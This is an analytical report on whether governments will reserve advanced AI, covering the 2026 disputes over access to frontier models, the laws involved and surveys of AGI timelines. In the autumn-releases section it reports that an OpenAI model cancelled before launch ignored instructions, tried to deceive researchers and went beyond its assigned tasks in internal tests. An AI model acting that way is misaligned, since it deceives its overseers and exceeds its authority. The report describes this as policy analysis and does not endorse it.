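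6.6 × 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.65 million seconds,

or about 19 days. Its 100,000 chips would be less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, too small a share for estimates from chip sales to reveal. The calculation covers only the final training run, and a developer also needs many experiments and people who know how to do them. But it shows that a government could hide a model of roughly GPT-5's scale more easily than one that required a gigawatt site, which satellites can photograph.

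In 2019 a government laboratory had the largest AI computer, so US officials could have asked the laboratory what it was being used for. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments may struggle to know what AI can do or how much computing power their own country has, now that most of the machines are in private hands and companies are less open about their research. They suggest requiring companies to report this information.

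Michael said that one of the Pentagon's mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model", because the supplier might fall behind. His worry suggests that the department had no better model of its own on the same networks. His remark is weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies, which could have a model that Maven's users don't know about.

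## Government limits on access to frontier models in 2026

The Pentagon gave up Claude after a dispute over how it could use the model. In the following months, the US government also cut off public access to another Anthropic model, asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models, and reportedly began choosing which companies got early access to others. The government's control of access grew quickly in 2026, but private companies still built and owned the models. For the prediction to come true, states would have to go further and keep advanced systems for themselves.

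### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Harris and Cho, writing for the Congressional Research Service, describe a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had reportedly lasted months before the government acted. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the first objection, but not the second.

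On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this could have forced Amazon, which supplies computing to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, to choose between them.

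The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from its AI website and its list of government-wide contracts. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, while others waited to see what would happen. But on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT because OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

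Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Defense Department had made its designation under two laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one of those laws, along with the president's order, on 26 March, and the General Services Administration restored Anthropic to its lists. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. The judge found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech, its Fifth Amendment right to due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow proper procedures and give reasons for their decisions.

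Anthropic lost the other lawsuit on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law. The department may therefore continue to remove all Anthropic products from its own systems. Together, the rulings let the military refuse to use Claude but stop it from ordering its contractors to avoid Anthropic altogether.

This dispute counts against the prediction. The public could use Claude on their phones while the world's best-funded military was removing it from its computers. But the government restricted only its own use of Claude, and only in part. It had other frontier models, and Anthropic said it released its next restricted model, Mythos 5, "in collaboration with" the government. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have had wider use of Claude, and the public would still have had access.

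### Mythos and the June order

The first restricted release of 2026 was Anthropic's own decision. In April, the company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

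The White House then drafted an executive order on models of this kind. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Some objected that government review would slow American developers in their race with China. Others feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that reduced the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

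The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
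3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together select the partners who get the model early.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that outperformed every doctor and lawyer but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The procedure therefore does not separate specialised AI from general AI. The 30 days run before the partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have exclusive access before a public release.

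The order gives the main role in testing to the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. Lawfare points out that a civilian office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had previously run the government's evaluations of frontier models. Under the order, NIST's director is one of the officials whom the agencies consult.

Two parts of the order are hard to reconcile with a plan to reserve advanced AI for the government. One directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under the other, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or any other approval before release.

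### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of companies and organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The same day, it released Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a model of the same class made safe for general use.

Three days later the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on both models. It required Anthropic to keep them from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". A German engineer at a company in California would have lost access while her American colleagues kept it. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, perhaps because companies that sell over the internet usually don't know their customers' citizenship and it had no practical way to exclude only foreigners.

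The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might show how the administration would regulate AI in future. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the ban to security fears. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored both models. The brief episode showed that the US government could cut off worldwide access to a popular general-purpose model with one order, though it did not take the model for itself.

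### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a few trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked it to limit the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day.

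The decision was formally OpenAI's, since no law required it to agree. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the request carried an implicit threat, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline only two weeks earlier. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have refused without that example, but Altman's complaint makes it unlikely that the company would have chosen the delay on its own.

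*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mid-July CNBC report that the administration was now deciding which companies got the restricted models. Anthropic had previously chosen its own Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC's two anonymous sources said that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

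Both accounts could be accurate if a company is free to stay out of the programme but, once in it, has to accept the government's decisions about its partners. That would still give the government more control than the executive order does, since the order describes the selection of partners as a collaboration.

The administration reportedly completed the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them. They were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, which models they covered, who had been able to read them and whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He again called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His two articles are not independent confirmation of each other, but the Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are well to the right of his, had reached the same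 conclusion in June.

### The autumn releases

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (The Straits Times) reports that some cybersecurity customers got access on 3 September, and that OpenAI said it would extend access to other customers, except those on its free or cheapest plans. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, began to get access a day later. After that, more people lacked access because of the price than because of security checks.

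Google followed a similar pattern with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September and at first offered only to selected cybersecurity organisations, through a programme called Fairwind. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google checked each organisation, restricted access to approved teams, and prohibited sharing or reselling the model. Google gave no date for a public release, and Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider access would have to wait until US agencies and the partners had finished testing. On 13 October Google announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

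Reports differ on what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the launch after the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. But a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted the "rollout" on 28 September, which could suggest that some customers already had the model. OpenAI more likely cancelled it before release, because the launch was not due until the following month and neither report mentions any customer having it. Claims of a limited release may confuse it with GPT-6 Astra, which did go to a small group first.

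A smaller model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, did reach the public. By 27 October OpenAI was selling it to subscribers on its Plus plan and above, and to developers at $1 per million input tokens. Yet OpenAI rates Terra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

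OpenAI kept Astra's safeguards in place for Terra, so subscribers got a model with dangerous abilities but could not use them freely. If the safeguards work, a company can sell a model to everyone and reserve its hacking skills for approved users. This restriction fits the prediction better than anything else about these releases, but it applies to one kind of ability and the company controls it.

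### Who went without, and for how long

The table lists the main restricted releases of 2026, with Terra for comparison.

| Model | First users | Public date | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, April | None; the related Fable 5 came out on 9 June | About two months, counting Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, 9 June | None reported | No end reported | Anthropic, working with the government |
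| Claude Fable 5 | The public | 9 June, then unavailable from 12 to 30 June | 18 days offline | Commerce Department for foreigners, Anthropic for everyone else |
| GPT-5.6 | A few trusted partners, 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some cybersecurity customers, 3 September | 4 September, on the Business and Pro plans | 1 day | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Approved cybersecurity organisations, 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Google, while US agencies tested the model |
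| GPT-6.1 Astra | No reported outside users | None | Launch cancelled | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Paying users and developers, October | The same release | None | OpenAI |

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone, including, as far as anyone has reported, the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limited several other models to chosen organisations, most of them private. The government took none of these models for its exclusive use. The closest provision in the executive order gives the government access up to 30 days before the trusted partners.

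When the government was involved, the public waited about two or three weeks for access. Open-weight models usually take several months to catch up with closed ones, so the closed model was available again long before an open-weight equivalent existed. The delays could still matter to someone defending a network, but they did not leave governments as the only holders of advanced AI. The main exception is Mythos 5, whose restrictions had no announced end, although its users were mostly companies rather than military or intelligence agencies.

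### The legal tools

The government used several different powers, and each can do only part of what the prediction requires.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The June order could apply to foreign residents because American law counts the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But export controls are a poor way to reserve a model for the state, because they do not by themselves stop an American company from selling it to American citizens. Citizens lost access to Fable only because Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The department also cannot recall a model that a Chinese company has already published, just as the government could not use its encryption rules in the 1990s to recall software that had spread abroad.

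Through procurement, an agency can insist on contract terms, such as permission for any lawful use, and buy from another company if the first refuses. This works best on firms that depend on government orders, and Anthropic did not depend on them. Apart from the Pentagon contract, its only award in the government's public spending database was $18,960 from the State Department, and its annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May, during the dispute.

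A supply-chain designation is a harsher procurement measure. Congress passed the law at issue in California, Section 3252 of Title 10, to let the military exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. The law that the appeals court considered, Section 4713 of Title 41, extends a similar power to civilian agencies. The California court did not allow Hegseth to turn the designation into a general boycott, which would have made it a way to punish a company for refusing the government's terms.

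The Defense Production Act could in principle give the government more power over frontier models. Congress passed it in 1950 so that presidents could require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Such an order might give the government priority access to a model or the computers that run it, but it would not necessarily exclude other users. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models. The government is not known to have used it to restrict Mythos, Fable or GPT-5.6.

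The request to OpenAI is the hardest to challenge because it used no formal power, and a company that agrees voluntarily has nothing to appeal. The courts have therefore tested only the government's treatment of Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic filed both lawsuits in March, before the export controls existed, and the government lifted those controls in less than three weeks.

A compulsory licence would face further legal difficulties. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Congress could give that permission by passing a law. The First Amendment might also protect some of what developers publish, such as their algorithms, and Congress could not remove any such protection through legislation.

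### The case for control

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says the matter is urgent because the most advanced models can find unknown flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little human help. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, so early access gives defenders a chance to start before attackers have the same model.

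On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinted from Axios). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody's messages are in immediate danger, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A practical attack would give any government a good reason to delay the model until people had replaced the encryption, and an intelligence agency a good reason to keep the attack secret. But unlike GCHQ's discoveries in the 1970s, the Claude discovery came from a private company, which announced it.

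The security argument is strongest for short delays. Two weeks may be enough for a large software company to fix its worst flaws, but a rural hospital can take much longer to install the updates. Limiting access to a small list of partners also leaves most defenders without the model. The June order partly addresses this by directing officials to widen access for hospitals, banks and utilities. A longer delay would help these organisations more, but attackers could probably use an open-weight model with similar abilities within months, which would end the benefit of waiting.

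### The case against unchecked control

Conner mainly objects that the president can now decide who gets the most powerful AI without a specific law, published rules or a court's approval. The government could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model and approve a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release.

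Conner gives no evidence that any of this has happened. The export controls lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13, which looks more like hurried caution than an attempt to destroy a company. But the worry about retaliation has some basis. A federal judge found that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's free-speech rights, and the Commerce Department restricted the same company's models while that case was ongoing. The finding doesn't prove that the export controls were also a punishment, but it makes unexplained decisions harder to trust.

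One argument for secrecy is that publishing a hacking test would help companies avoid the threshold and help foreign governments learn what American models can do. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. This seems right, because keeping the tests secret doesn't require hiding who must take them or what happens to those who fail.

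The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mostly about who should hold the power to restrict models and under what rules. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights two days after the order, notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing but builds "the scaffolding" for it, a government test for dangerous abilities. Conner's proposed system would delay some models, but it would not give the state sole use of them.

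### What the companies asked for in November

On 30 November, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, the leaders of several AI companies asked for stricter limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make them compulsory. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposed five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally.
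- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or further training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- The law would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.
- The law would also control the overall pace of AI development.

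To limit AI self-improvement, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months. If the wait delayed the next model by as long, it would use up between a sixth and half of that lead. Perhaps for this reason, he also supported three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology. Lawmakers were trying to add them to a defence bill due by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

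Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly well-behaved AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

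Anthropic also took its own steps, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January and introducing a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though The Business Times describes only the delay of one model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and setting up restricted computer clusters to protect its models from theft.

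Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that a large company selling one family of models can afford audits, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates usually reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks has a point about the cost, and Congress could address much of it by applying the rules only above a certain level of capability, though this would not address the danger from smaller models.

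Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. He wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, Congress had passed no new law on the subject, and the companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made legislation more likely.

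These proposals could make parts of the prediction come true. If regulators blocked the training of a model, nobody would have it, including the government, unless the law made an exception for military or intelligence use. If Congress enacted the Casar-Sanders ban and other countries passed similar bans, the most capable forms of AI might never appear, because of the law rather than a limit on what computers can do. A military exception would bring the world much closer to the prediction, because the state could then train models that it forbade companies to build.

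### China and the European Union

China already requires government approval, which the American order expressly does not. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public. They mainly control chatbot output, whereas the American procedure is about hacking. The rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing open-weight models.

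The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla used about a seventeenth of that amount, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used more than six times the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and try to reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. They can release a model without permission, but the Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw it.

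A European developer can therefore tell from its own computing records whether the rules apply, which an American developer cannot do with a classified test. However, training compute is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments may use systems for those purposes that companies could not legally sell.

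## Surveys and forecasts of when general AI will arrive

The companies and officials who argued over access in 2026 mostly expected much more capable AI within a few years. Most AI researchers and forecasters also expect general AI to arrive, but their median dates range from 2028 to 2098. Part of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

### AI researchers

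The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts published its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent answered, leaving 1,580 after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

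The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which will exist once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first round and 2047 in the 2023 round. HLMI is a much higher standard than AGI as commonly defined, which only requires a machine to match people at most cognitive tasks. The same researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for AGI.

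Frontier AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the sample probably includes too few of their staff, who tend to expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates to the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who ignore a survey may still hold different opinions from those who answer it.

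### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labour" (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). Full automation of labour arrives when this is true of every occupation. The table gives the year by which each milestone was forecast to have an even chance of being reached.

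| Year of answers | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are inconsistent. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would choose. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the groups were far too large for chance to produce a difference of 69 years.

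AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. People who gave a date for all jobs may have first thought about particular ones, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. "Every task" is more abstract, so the hardest cases are easier to overlook. If AI Impacts had asked only about jobs in 2024, its headline date would have fallen near the end of the century.

The dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three probabilities, each tied to a year. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose three people give HLMI a 90, 40 and 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The headline date is the year when the combined chance reaches 50 per cent, so it would be 2050 if analysts used the mean, but later if they used the median,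 which is only 40 per cent.

This method is poorly suited to testing the claim that HLMI will never arrive, because the curves that AI Impacts fits all approach 100 per cent eventually. A respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible is therefore counted as expecting it very late.

### A forecast with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

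- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

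The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance is lower:

| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50 per cent in about 2057. The calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers as if they all came from one person.

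The event panelists had to forecast is also a vote, and experts can disagree about whether the same system counts as AGI, as they did in *Nature* in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. It once asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the world of 2030, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist who expects 20 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may think the chance of rapid progress is higher or lower than 20 per cent. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. It avoided that mistake in the AGI question by asking for a probability, though a majority might not recognise AGI until years after it arrived.

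### Forecasting sites and small teams

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities and build a record of accuracy, give much earlier dates. In July 2026, the site listed a median forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first "general AI system" (about 1,900).

Each question relies on a short list of tests. A weakly general system must pass a Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. A general system must pass a harder Turing test, answer questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. A system could do all this and still be worse at law than a good lawyer, so the dates are understandably earlier than the panel's. The volunteers may also expect more from AI than most people do, since they chose to spend their time forecasting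 it.

In December 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027. Over the next seven months, it moved ten months further into the future, even as models improved quickly. The forecasters may have become more doubtful, but they may also have noticed that the question can't resolve until someone runs these particular tests and publishes the results.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly further. The group's model originally predicted an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software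 engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than AGI and could arrive in a world of specialised systems, although an AI that good at programming would probably help its owner build more general ones.

Other teams with good reputations also disagree. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, lists about a 28 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, gives a median date of 2039 for something more advanced, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That is earlier than the expert panel's date for AGI. But Sentinel assumes that neither governments nor companies slow development and that no catastrophe intervenes. A slowdown is a serious possibility after the pauses and proposed laws of 2026.

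### How much probability is left for "never"

The expert panel's 80 per cent leaves 20 per cent for no recognised AGI before 2100. That is a ceiling on the probability of the prediction's first claim, at least for the median expert, because "never" also rules out every later century. Several kinds of future make up the 20 per cent:

- A war, a ban or some other disaster stops development.
- AGI exists but costs more than five times as much as human labour.
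- AI surpasses the best professionals in nearly every occupation but not in all of them.
- A government builds AGI and keeps it, so that it is never commercially available.
- Computing yields excellent specialised systems and nothing broader.

Only the last fits the claim that specialised systems are all we will get. It is also unlikely, since companies already sell general-purpose models. If AGI does not arrive this century, the most likely reason is that models like today's improved but remained unreliable or too limited in some important way.

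The words "commercially available" make the 80 per cent a forecast about access as well as capability. Taken literally, it means the median expert thinks someone will probably sell AGI, which conflicts with the claim that states will keep advanced AI from the public. This is weak evidence, though, because panelists were probably thinking about capability when they answered, and a product can be on sale without everyone being allowed to buy it.

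Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller survey that asked more directly whether AGI is possible. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Four respondents (3.9 per cent) said nobody could build it, 22.3 per cent said it already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years.

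In the same survey, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Doubt about present methods is therefore common among these researchers, but only 3.9 per cent thought general AI was impossible. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be twice or half as large. Nor is this figure an estimate of the probability that general AI is impossible, because the other 96 per cent may each have some doubt.

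### How far to trust the dates

AI researchers know how current systems work, but that does not make them good at predicting dates. In spring 2026 the institute asked the expert panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, using METR's measure. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had almost reached the year-end forecast with more than seven months to go.

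Another approach is to extrapolate from the inputs to AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate that each year computing hardware provides 1.5 times as much calculation for the same money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the group rounds down to ten. At that rate, it would increase ten-billion-fold in a decade.

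Small errors in the yearly growth rate become enormous over ten years. Sixfold yearly growth would give a 60-million-fold increase, while 15-fold growth would give almost 600-billion-fold, nearly 10,000 times as much. Nobody knows exactly how much any given increase would improve AI's abilities. Genewein and colleagues think AGI may be possible within a decade or less, but that the present approach may equally reach its natural limits by 2030. They warn that with this much uncertainty, a median date may not be very informative for decision-makers.

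Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that only a minority think AGI will never arrive. They are much weaker evidence about whether AGI is possible. Researchers read the same papers and follow the same product launches, so their 1,580 answers are far from independent. If an undiscovered barrier to general AI existed, the survey results would be the same.

### Forecasts of government control

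Few people have published forecasts about who will hold advanced AI, and most of these forecasts are old or have very few participants. They mainly concern nationalisation in the United States.

| Question | Probability | Forecasters | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US government take control of any American AI company or project before 2029? | 20% | 82 | November 2025 |
| Will the group that develops the first AGI be part of a nationalised organisation? | 12% | 69 | December 2024 |
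| Will any frontier AI company undergo "hard" nationalisation before 2030? | 40% | 2 | Undated |
| Will any frontier AI company undergo "soft" nationalisation before 2030? | 75% | 2 | Undated |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and the second from Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. Both figures predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export controls of June 2026, so later forecasts might be higher. The last two rows come from Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* and deserve almost no weight because they are the opinions of two people.

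The meaning of "nationalised" also varies. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a question from the prediction market Manifold, counts a forced conversion into a state-owned company or a merger into a government agency as total nationalisation. It also counts comprehensive government control, for example when most of the following are true:

- All staff are federal employees with security clearances.
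- The government appoints the executives or has to approve them.
- The company's research is classified and belongs to the government.
- The government is the only legal distributor of the company's products.

Only the last of these directly concerns what the public can get, and a company could count as nationalised without meeting it. Soft nationalisation requires less, namely direct federal oversight in at least two of three categories of control.

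A government can also buy part of a company. In June 2026, FutureSearch's *Kalshi forecasts* (2026) put the chance that the US government would own any share of Anthropic by January 2027 at 20 per cent, and reported that the government was negotiating for a stake in OpenAI. The Commerce Department had already signed letters of intent for a $2 billion quantum computing package that included minority stakes in several firms. But a shareholder has no obvious reason to stop a company from selling to the public, since sales make the shares more valuable.

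Nationalisation is a poor guide to who will have access. A state-owned service can be open to everyone, as state railways are, and a government can restrict access without owning the company. The Commerce Department's order led to Fable going offline for 18 days, though the government owned no part of Anthropic. The 12 per cent forecast also assumes that someone develops AGI, so it can't support a prediction that nobody will. None of these forecasts covers whether ordinary people will be able to use models about as good as the best ones governments have, and the prediction is that they won't.

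## The record of past predictions

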